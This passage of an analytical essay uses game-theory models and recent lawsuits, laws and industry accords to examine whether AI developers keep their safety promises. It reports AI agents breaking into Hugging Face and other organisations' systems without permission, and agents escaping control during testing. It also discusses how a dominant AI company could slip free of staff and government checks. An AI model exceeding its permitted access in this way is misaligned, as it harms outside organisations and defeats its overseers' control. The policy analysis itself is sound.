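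Employees can punish a developer for endangering strangers, because some of them joined to prevent that. The clearest example is Jan Leike, an experienced researcher who left OpenAI's alignment team and joined Anthropic, a close rival, in the same month. OpenAI also lost Ilya Sutskever, one of its co-founders, but it remained a leading developer despite both departures.

A public resignation can also help the companies it criticises. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a post on X that called for a pause in AI development. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the companies saw the post as a chance to promote their safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders. They were also trying to raise money before selling shares to the public. Coxon was protesting against the direction of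 the technology, so his departure is weak evidence of how staff respond to a particular broken promise.

Investors have had few chances to show what they think of broken AI safety promises. As of late September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so economists could not run event studies on their earlier conduct. Google's parent company is publicly traded, but a safety report published a few weeks late is far too small an event to detect in its share price.

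A developer listed on a stock exchange could lose much more by breaking some of its promises. If it falsely tells investors that it applies certain safeguards, it deceives them directly. That would make the breach more like false accounting, which damaged companies' reputations most in these studies. But breaking a promise would probably affect investors much less if they didn't consider it important to the company's value.

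Customers have shown little sign of punishing developers for weakening their promises. Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in the months after it withdrew its commitment to pause. Nobody knows how much it would have earned if it had kept the commitment, and customers may also have been responding to its better models or its stand against the Pentagon. But if the withdrawal did reduce Anthropic's sales, the loss was too small to stop that growth.

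OpenAI also kept much of its influence after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September Sam Altman attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI and signed the White House accord on safety controls. Both invitations came within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. Governments may want to hear from a developer that builds some of the most capable models, even if they distrust it.

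A government can also punish a company for keeping its word, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic. ABC News reports that President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". A developer that hopes to please the current administration may therefore not gain by keeping every safety promise, although state governments may take a different view.

Journalists can't punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere, but their reporting can give others a reason to act. However, the mining study suggests that a story like the one about OpenAI's promised computing power can have much less effect in a busy week, and most weeks in 2026 brought a new model, an incident or a quarrel in Washington. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as military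 uses of AI. If she is right, developers can influence which of their failures the public hears about.

### How a promise becomes a legal risk

Governments have a stronger reason to punish harm to outsiders when markets don't. Armour, Mayer and Polo argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against outsiders than for wrongs against customers and investors.

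California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some of a developer's promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law protects strangers as well as customers, because it defines a catastrophic risk by the number of people hurt or the damage done.

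SB 53 penalises a developer for breaching its framework but still lets it revise the framework. The main requirement is that the developer publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days of making a material change. A developer that expects to miss a requirement could therefore avoid the penalty by loosening it first.

Laws against deceiving consumers cover many more statements. Even a company that was free to say nothing about safety can break these laws if it misleads people about a safeguard it advertises. Failing to keep a promise does not by itself prove deception, because the company may have meant to keep it. A statement about current practice, such as a claim that every model has already passed a certain test, is easier to prove false.

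The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had demanded information from both companies about possible violations of consumer protection law, including documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. An inquiry does not establish that either company did anything wrong, but executives now have to prepare for the agency to compare their public statements with internal documents.

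The FTC's dealings with Facebook show how a promise can become more binding after a first violation. The agency accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy, and in 2012 the company settled by accepting a legally binding order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. If the FTC obtained similar orders against AI developers, later breaches could cost them much more.

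Eight states had sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws by 18 October 2026, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accused the company of misleading the state's residents about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*).

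Texas sued OpenAI a few days later. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and, unusually, seeks to hold Altman personally liable. If a court counted a million misled users as a million violations, the maximum would be $10 billion. Courts may count violations much more narrowly, but these laws could still expose a developer to larger penalties than SB 53 does. Texas also wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, which would stop OpenAI from deciding on its own whether they are ready.

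These October cases mainly concern harm to ChatGPT users. California's suit of 16 November reaches further, to the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI's safety and security promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky.

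Bonta also argues that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the public's rights or safety. Such a claim does not require that a customer received a bad product. If the claim succeeds, the state would have a way to punish a developer for endangering strangers, which is the part of the problem customers are least likely to solve.

The case also shows that even a government can find it difficult to obtain evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and other limited material. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every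 major developer has identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has yet decided whether the state's claims are true. If the case goes to trial, OpenAI may have to explain under oath what it knew and when, which could reveal more than the company has published.

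### Why penalties may lead developers to promise less

A developer can avoid the penalty for breaking a promise by never making it. Suppose a promise would earn a developer trust worth B. There is a probability s that the promise will become so expensive that the developer breaks it, in which case it loses L in trust and pays a legal penalty F. Making the promise is worthwhile if

B > s(L + F).

Suppose B is 50, L is 100 and there is a 20% chance that the developer will break the promise. Without a legal penalty, the expected loss from making the promise is 20, which is less than B, so the developer makes it. With a penalty of 200, the expected loss rises to 60 and the developer stays silent. A developer with only a 5% chance of breaking the same promise would still make it, because its expected loss is 15 even with the penalty.

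In this example the penalty makes the remaining promises more believable, because it discourages the developer that is more likely to break its word from making one. But that developer would have kept its promise four times out of five. If it now takes fewer precautions because nobody expects them, the public may be less safe. A cautious lawyer could also talk an honest developer out of a useful promise, since nobody can predict what the next model will be like.

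Developers can reduce their legal risk while still making safety commitments by keeping them vague. They can write that they "aim" to do something, or leave out dates and measurable standards. SB 53 limits this vagueness by requiring a framework that covers certain topics, but it lets the developer choose many of the thresholds and safeguards. Lawmakers could limit it further by setting some minimum safeguards and reserving the heaviest penalties for lies about what a company is already doing. A developer could then announce an ambitious goal without risking the heaviest penalties if it honestly fell short.

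Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. The timing fits the theory, but competition explains the withdrawal at least as well. Anthropic had already given itself room to respond to careless rivals before California enacted the law, and the same rewrite that removed the promise also committed the company to regular risk reports, which gave regulators new statements to check.

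To separate the two explanations, researchers could look at which promises developers drop. Competition should lead developers to abandon promises that are hard to keep. Fear of lawsuits should also lead them to soften promises that are easy to keep but easy to prove broken, such as a fixed date for publishing a report. Researchers could compare developers that SB 53 covers with those below its $500 million revenue threshold, before and after the law took effect. If a developer removed firm deadlines from its legally enforceable framework while its executives kept making the same promises in interviews, that would be especially strong evidence that it feared lawsuits.

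## Can rival developers hold one another to their promises?

When a developer skimps on safeguards to release a model early, its competitors lose business. They understand the technology better than most customers and regulators do, so they may notice the lapse sooner. They can retaliate by skimping too, and fear of that could keep everyone careful.

### Two developers and a repeated temptation

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, decide each quarter whether to hold back, by finishing their safeguards before releasing a model, or to race. The table shows each developer's profit for the quarter, with A's first.

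| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A earns 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A earns 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each earns 1, when both could have earned 3 by holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single quarter, a promise to hold back does not help, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

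Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each developer holds back until the other races, and after that races for ever. If q is the weight a developer gives to the next quarter relative to this one, keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − q). Breaking it is worth 5 + q/(1 − q), because the developer earns 5 once and then 1 in every later quarter. Mutual restraint lasts if

3/(1 − q) ≥ 5 + q/(1 − q), which means q ≥ 1/2.

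More generally, let T be the profit from racing alone, R the profit when both hold back, and P the profit when both race. The condition is then q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The collapse of a cartel benefits its customers by lowering prices, but if a developer retaliates against a rival's broken safety promises by dropping its own, the public faces two careless companies instead of one. A developer that worries about catastrophe might therefore refuse to retaliate, and a rival that expects this can break its promises without fear of retaliation.

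### Why larger and less equal groups find it harder

In a larger group, a company that races alone can take business from more rivals. Suppose it gains 2 at the expense of each one that holds back. With n developers, racing alone then earns 3 + 2(n − 1). If the others take k quarters to find out, mutual restraint lasts only if

qᵏ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

The table gives the smallest value of q that satisfies this condition.

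| Number of developers | Rivals find out within one quarter | Two quarters | Four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

A healthy company in a stable market could easily give the next quarter a weight of 0.96, but a company that is short of money or expects its products to be obsolete within a year might not. An agreement is also more likely to fail when it includes more developers. If one breach ends the agreement and each of six developers has a 95% chance of keeping its promise for a year, the agreement has a 74% chance of lasting that long.

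In a June 2026 post quoted by Quartz, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". This is a good reason to want independent evaluators inside the companies. Amodei calls such evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. If they cut the time needed to find a breach from a year to three months, the q that four developers need would fall from 0.93 to 0.75.

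Rivals in unequal positions face a different problem, because a joint slowdown tends to preserve the current ranking. Suppose the leader earns 4 when both hold back and the follower earns 2, while the other profits stay the same. The leader will hold back if its q is at least 0.25, but the follower needs a q of at least 0.75. The agreement therefore depends on the company that gains least from it. A leader that wants the agreement to last could share its safety methods or let the follower catch up before the limits take effect.

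Some developers will stay outside any American agreement. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, without falling behind (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so they disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take.

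Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement among competitors to delay product releases looks much like a cartel's agreement to restrict output, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

### Promises with a rival in the small print

Some developers' safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

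An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists three situations in which the company would match a safety standard. These situations mostly concern "highly capable" models, such as ones that could dramatically speed up research.

| Policy | What has to be true of rivals | What the company does then | What happens if nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own, but keeps them stronger than the rival's | Full safeguards stay |
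| Anthropic, February 2026 | None will soon have a highly capable model | Delays its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | All those with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments | Matches or exceeds their precautions, delaying if necessary | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | One has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it | No promise |

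OpenAI may reduce its safeguards only after proving that a rival was careless, so its policy keeps them in place when evidence is missing. Anthropic must delay only if it is convinced that its rivals are either far behind or all careful, which leaves it free to continue when it lacks evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. If it had four relevant competitors, all of them careful, and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have that evidence about all four only 41% of the time.

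Anthropic's appendix also leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Neither of the first two conditions holds in that case, and the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay.

A weakness of OpenAI's clause is that the least careful company sets the minimum. If full safeguards score 100 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 20, OpenAI could meet the clause's last condition with a score of 21. The only real restraint left would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

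### Reciprocity or a ready excuse

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs submitted by other people played the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won both. It began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's previous move, so it never cheated first, answered every breach in the next round, and went back to cooperating the round after its opponent did.

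A developer's safety commitment can include a reciprocal clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival breaks its own commitment. Suppose a rival releases a model without the safeguards it promised, and an outside evaluator confirms this. The developer gives notice, relaxes its own safeguards in proportion, and restores them when the rival does the same. A rival that knows this in advance has less to gain from breaking its promise first. The clause is an excuse for lowering standards if the developer alone decides that a breach has happened, relaxes its safeguards more than the rival did, or never restores them.

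The response also has to hurt the rival. If a developer drops its safeguards to release a model three months sooner, it may take some of the rival's sales. But if it only removes a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the rival loses almost nothing and has no reason to change. OpenAI justifies its clause on the grounds that one company's safeguards achieve less when a rival offers the same dangerous capability without any. That may be true, but the clause is not really meant as a punishment, and this reasoning does nothing to discourage the rival.

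Outsiders can also ask how often a clause would excuse a developer from its promise. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to three of the nine companies it assessed in July 2026. When that many companies fail, a developer can nearly always point to a careless competitor, so a clause that excuses it whenever any competitor falls short barely restrains it.

A company's response when rivals improve their safeguards is also informative, since a company looking for an excuse to relax its own will react only when rivals get worse. The third promise in Anthropic's appendix is a modest commitment to try to match a rival's better safeguards. Amodei's "race to the top" likewise relies on developers copying better practices to attract recruits and customers, with no need for threats. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy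 its safety practices, and he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise those practices because they want to fit in, which could mislead other companies about what attracts staff. Copying seems likely to spread practices that are cheap or popular, but much less likely to spread a long delay.

### Waiting for everyone else

In the summer of 2026, developers began to say publicly that they might slow down if others did. In their June post, Clark and Favaro argued that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others (Quartz). They thought a company that stopped alone would mostly change who was in the lead.

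In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to have a pause later but did not want one yet.

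None of this committed a company to anything. The July signatories were employees asking for tools, and a company could build those tools, help its rivals use them and still decline to slow down. But the statement may have affected expectations. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". If every developer is willing to slow down if the others do, they could all slow down or all continue, and either outcome would be consistent with what they had said. They are more likely to slow down if each knows that the others are willing, and knows that the others know it too.

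### Why a distrusted group has less reason to behave

Outsiders often know too little about companies in the same industry to tell them apart. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) shows how this can trap a whole group in a bad reputation. In his model, people judge each member partly by its own record, which they see imperfectly, and partly by how the group has behaved.

Suppose customers rely on a developer's promises only if they think there is at least a 70% chance that it keeps them, and that they find out about half of the developers that have broken one. If 80% of developers keep their promises, customers should think that a developer with no known breach is

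0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 89%

likely to be one of them, so they rely on it. If only 40% of developers keep their promises, the same clean record gives

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 57%,

and customers rely on nobody. An opportunist in the first industry could lose their trust by breaking a promise. In the second it has no trust to lose, so it breaks promises whenever that pays, and the industry goes on deserving its reputation.

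Tirole found that such distrust can outlast the people who caused it. After a wave of bad behaviour, newcomers inherit the suspicion. They gain little by behaving well, so some behave badly, and the next newcomers inherit it too. A short clean-up may also fail, because people need time to notice that the group has improved.

A developer can escape Tirole's trap by making its own record easier to see. If customers found out about 90% of promise-breakers instead of half, a clean record would raise their estimate to 87% even in the distrusted industry. This gives an honest developer a reason to invite evaluators in when its competitors will not. The trap is also less of a danger with large business customers, who can compare a handful of well-known companies, than with legislators and the public, who are more likely to judge "the AI industry" as a whole.

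### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. At the end of the 1980s the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt its principles and codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. In its first decade the programme had no outside certification and no real penalties for members that fell short.

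Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They followed about 3,600 facilities at some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's officially recorded toxic emissions, weighted by how harmful each chemical was, with those of similar-sized facilities in the same line of business. Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme began, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

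King and Lenox concluded that an industry will find it hard to regulate itself without explicit sanctions. A polluting company could benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it called for. Because companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. The programme may also have encouraged non-members to improve.

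Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later addressed the first problem by accounting for companies' reasons for joining. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that the programme raised toxic pollution at members' plants by about 16% compared with similar plants elsewhere. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that it cut accidents by more than two thirds. An accident is easy to see and damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly affects other people. If the same pattern held for AI, voluntary standards would do more to stop agents from escaping their test environments than to reduce risks that fall mainly on people outside the company.

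### Four endorsements in nine hours

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours. Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Amodei had proposed that companies admit evaluators, that companies in democracies then coordinate on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators.

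Many people did not believe the companies. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would protect them from competition. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley had also warned that a slowdown could lock in the leading companies' advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

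Collective reputation explains part of this reaction. Olson describes critics who distrusted the leading developers as a group, as well as the safety organisations that employ their former staff. But the critics also had reasons specific to these companies. Anthropic was about to seek $100 billion from investors, and the investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but that his proposals would also benefit Anthropic's business. A better record would not remove that suspicion, because a market leader benefits from a freeze whether or not it is honest.

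Sacks had at least proposed a fair test, and the companies passed part of it. OpenAI paused some of its training for a second time that month, and by the end of November Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Each acted alone, partly for its own security, so neither step showed that the companies could hold one another to a shared limit.

### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the endorsements, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and the chief executives signed for the other five.

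The accord asks each company for four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the controls should track what models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release, and keep them from breaking into other systems. The committee should make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models, which was the subject of the September endorsements.

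The accord carries no penalties, and President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The threat of legislation could substitute for penalties, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. But a law would punish all the signatories for one company's failure. For example, if a strict law would cost each of the six signatories $1 billion, and one company's sham audit makes that law five percentage points more likely, the audit adds an expected cost of $50 million for that company and $300 million for all six. If the sham audit saves the company $100 million, the company still gains by going ahead.

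There are still good reasons to expect the companies to do most of what they signed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they had already adopted several of the practices, so they have little temptation to break the agreement. Rivals can easily see whether a company has appointed an auditor and a board committee, and can complain at the regular meetings if it has not. Every signatory also suffers when one company's agents attack somebody, because the public blames the industry.

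The accord is much less likely to change how the companies behave when safety is expensive. Deutscher points out that leading developers already had the kind of controls the accord describes, and that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in got past one of them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed an incident. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. A board committee that receives such warnings directly could help, but only if its members are willing to overrule the executives.

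The accord also resembles Responsible Care in its early years. A company with poor safety practices gets the same credit for signing as one with good practices, and the other signatories have no agreed way to expel it. But the accord already requires outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in its first decade. The signatories could fix both problems without government involvement by publishing every auditor's findings in the same format and removing any company that refused to take part.

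Amodei called the accord only "a start", and two months later he proposed a federal law to cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. A law can change the payoffs directly. In the example with two developers, a fine of more than 2 for each quarter of racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other developer did, so neither would need to threaten the other. The fine would not apply to a developer in a country without such a law.

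## Why might the largest stakes weaken the hold of reputation?

A developer protects its reputation because it expects to need people's trust again. That need could disappear if AI becomes powerful enough for one company or country to stop bargaining with everyone else. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", according to Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026). Sinha thinks language like this distorts people's understanding of AI and misdirects regulation. But even a developer that is wrong to expect a decisive win may be more willing to break its promises, because it acts on the future it expects.

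### A last round that everyone can see

Selten showed that a chain store's threats fail when everyone knows which town will be the last. Barro and Gordon acknowledge in a footnote that a known end would undo their reputational equilibrium in the same way. A breach in the last period goes unpunished, so "the solution unravels period by period".

Taken literally, the unravelling argument applies to few promises about AI, because nobody knows when a developer will stop needing trust. But an uncertain end date does not always prevent the unravelling. Suppose everyone is sure that the relationship will be over by the end of 2035 and thinks it may end sooner. If it is still going in 2035, that year is certainly the last, so nobody will believe a promise that falls due then, and the promises for earlier years fail in turn. Reputation can make promises credible only if people always think there is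 a real chance of another year.

### An end that could come in any year

In Barro and Gordon's model, a chance that the relationship will end lowers the discount factor, q, just as impatience would. Suppose a developer weights next year at 0.95 if it will still need outsiders' trust then, and there is a 30% chance it won't. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67.

Ordinary promises can stay credible despite a good deal of this risk. If a breach brings permanent distrust, a promise to meet the full standard is credible when q is at least one half. In this example, the developer's q stays above one half as long as the yearly chance of an ending is below about 47%. A company could therefore expect to need trust for only a little over two years on average and still have good reason to keep its routine promises.

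Above 47%, the developer has to promise slightly less than the full standard. At 50%, q is 0.475, and the smallest shortfall it can credibly promise is 5% of the shortfall it would choose under discretion.

The risk of an ending does more damage when outsiders forgive breaches quickly. If they distrust a developer for only one year after a breach, the smallest credible shortfall is about 3% of the discretionary shortfall when there is no chance of an ending, and 20% when the yearly chance is 30%.

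### A prize that comes only once

In the Barro–Gordon model, a prize that comes only once can weaken the hold of reputation, because it raises the temptation to break promises but not the later loss from doing so. A permanently larger gain from breaking promises raises both equally, so it does not weaken reputation.

Suppose a developer usually gains 1 by breaking a promise to meet the full standard. If the breach causes permanent distrust, the developer loses 1 in every later year. Those losses are worth q/(1 − q) today, where q is today's value of 1 received next year, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends first. The developer will therefore keep its promise unless a one-time opportunity makes a breach worth more than q/(1 − q) times the usual gain. The table combines a discount factor of 0.95 with different chances that the relationship ends.

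| Yearly chance that the relationship ends | Discount factor after allowing for this | Largest one-time gain that the promise can withstand, as a multiple of the usual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.9 |

If a breach usually gains the developer $500 million, the developer will turn down a gain of up to $9.5 billion when the relationship is sure to continue, but only up to about $1 billion if it has a 30% chance of ending each year. In the last row, the developer would break its promise even in an ordinary year.

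A developer facing a prize above the limit can still make a weaker promise. Suppose that in the year of the prize, each unit of unexpected shortfall is worth k times as much as usual. Without any concern for its reputation, the developer would choose a shortfall of k times the usual discretionary level, b/a. It will keep a promise to limit the shortfall to π if

k(b/a) − π ≤ (b/a)√[q/(1 − q)].

The right-hand side does not depend on k, so reputation can reduce the developer's shortfall by at most a fixed amount. That amount is 4.4 times the usual discretionary shortfall when there is no chance of an ending, and 1.4 times when the chance is 30%. If k is 10, the developer would otherwise choose a shortfall of 10, but can credibly promise 5.6 in the first case and 8.6 in the second.

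Catching breaches sooner helps much more against everyday temptations than against a single prize. If outsiders discovered a breach within three months instead of a year, an ordinary breach would earn the developer only about a quarter as much. With a 30% yearly chance of an ending, the promise could then withstand a one-time gain of about nine times this smaller amount, but that is only 2.3 times the original yearly gain, barely more than before. Outside evaluators who work inside a company could therefore make its ordinary promises far more reliable but do little to protect the promise that matters most.

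This argument assumes that the prize is a single gain. If powerful AI instead brings profits every year, and a developer earns them only while customers and governments trust it, then losing that trust also costs more. If each later year of trust becomes 20 times as valuable, a promise that could withstand a one-time gain of 2 from breaking it can withstand a gain of 40.

### Saving trust for the moment when it is worth most

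An opportunist may behave well because it intends to break its word later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. They can judge reliability only from actions, so someone earns credibility by repeatedly giving accurate information or providing useful services. Sobel also describes when it is then worthwhile to "cash in on" that reputation. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) concludes that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to get better opportunities later.

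Spies face the same choice. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) considers governments that have a double agent or have broken an enemy's code. Using such a resource may reveal it, so a government must decide whether to risk it now or save it for a more important event. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) studied a spy who holds back from acting on secret information so that the target keeps behaving openly. They note that in earlier models of advisers and firms, too, exploitation typically follows a period of building trust and then destroys that trust.

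A small calculation shows how this affects an AI developer's record. Suppose an opportunist gains 1 a year while it is trusted and nothing after it breaks its word, and that q is 0.95. It would then lose 19 in future trust by breaking a promise. Now add a 5% chance each year of an opportunity to gain 50 by breaking a promise, and suppose outsiders can't tell when it has arrived. The opportunist will take the opportunity when it comes. Until then, a breach would also lose it that chance, which raises the total loss to about 34.

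The prospect of a large betrayal therefore makes the opportunist more trustworthy in the meantime. It turns down ordinary temptations worth 20 or 30 that it would otherwise accept, and on average it keeps a perfect record for about twenty years. This can happen without anyone at the company plotting, since managers who sincerely intend to keep their promises would produce the same record until they first faced a prize of 50.

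This argument requires only that one opportunity be much larger than the rest and that people still rely on the developer when it arrives. Unlike the unravelling argument, it applies even if the relationship isn't close to its end. Outsiders can learn little about how a developer would act in that situation from the costly promises AI developers have kept so far. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms put a $200 million contract and some of its business customers at risk, whereas a decisive lead in AI could be worth more than the whole company.

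### Winners who no longer need anyone

Lenders can punish a government that defaults by refusing to lend to it again, but this works only if the government needs their loans. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1989) describes an alternative. A country borrows partly to get through bad years. If it stops repaying, it can put the money it would have sent to its creditors into foreign savings or insurance and use that in bad years instead. Once its debts are large enough, this leaves it better off than repaying. Lenders can foresee this, so a reputation for repayment cannot support the loans by itself. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to small countries depends on the "direct sanctions available to creditors", such as interfering with a defaulter's trade.

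A developer that breaks a safety promise still has its finished model, chips and cash. If the model is capable enough, these may replace the people who would have punished the developer.

Staff may lose their influence first. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. At that point, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without AI. A threat by its human researchers to resign would then have little effect. That would be a serious loss, because staff show the clearest signs of influencing developers of all the groups that act on safety promises.

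Besides resigning, employees can refuse to carry out an order. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that trained soldiers are more likely than automated drones to object to an unlawful command. An AI company whose models do its research and run its security checks has fewer people who could object or tell a journalist.

Customers and investors may keep their influence for longer. A developer could use a very capable model to run its own businesses instead of selling access to it, but those businesses would still need customers. The developer could also do without new investors once its profits covered the cost of new chips, but a company still making losses would take some time to reach that point.

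Governments are the hardest party for a winning AI company to do without, because they can use direct sanctions of the kind Bulow and Rogoff describe. A state can block a release, seize equipment or prosecute executives whether or not the company wants its good opinion. Amodei argues that the US government should have the power to stop or reverse the release of models that fail independent tests for certain severe risks, much as it can with unsafe aircraft. He also warns that AI could quickly make someone very powerful and let them bypass democratic checks. Since Congress can take several years to pass a law, a government that waits to see whether a winner behaves well may lose its best chance to create these sanctions.

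A catastrophe could also remove the penalty by leaving nobody able to impose it. Suppose the loss of trust would cost a developer $50 billion if people discovered a breach, and that the breach carries a 1% chance of ending civilisation. The developer would face that loss only in the other 99% of cases, so the risk of catastrophe lowers the expected penalty to $49.5 billion and slightly weakens the reputational deterrent.

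### What doubt about motives can rescue

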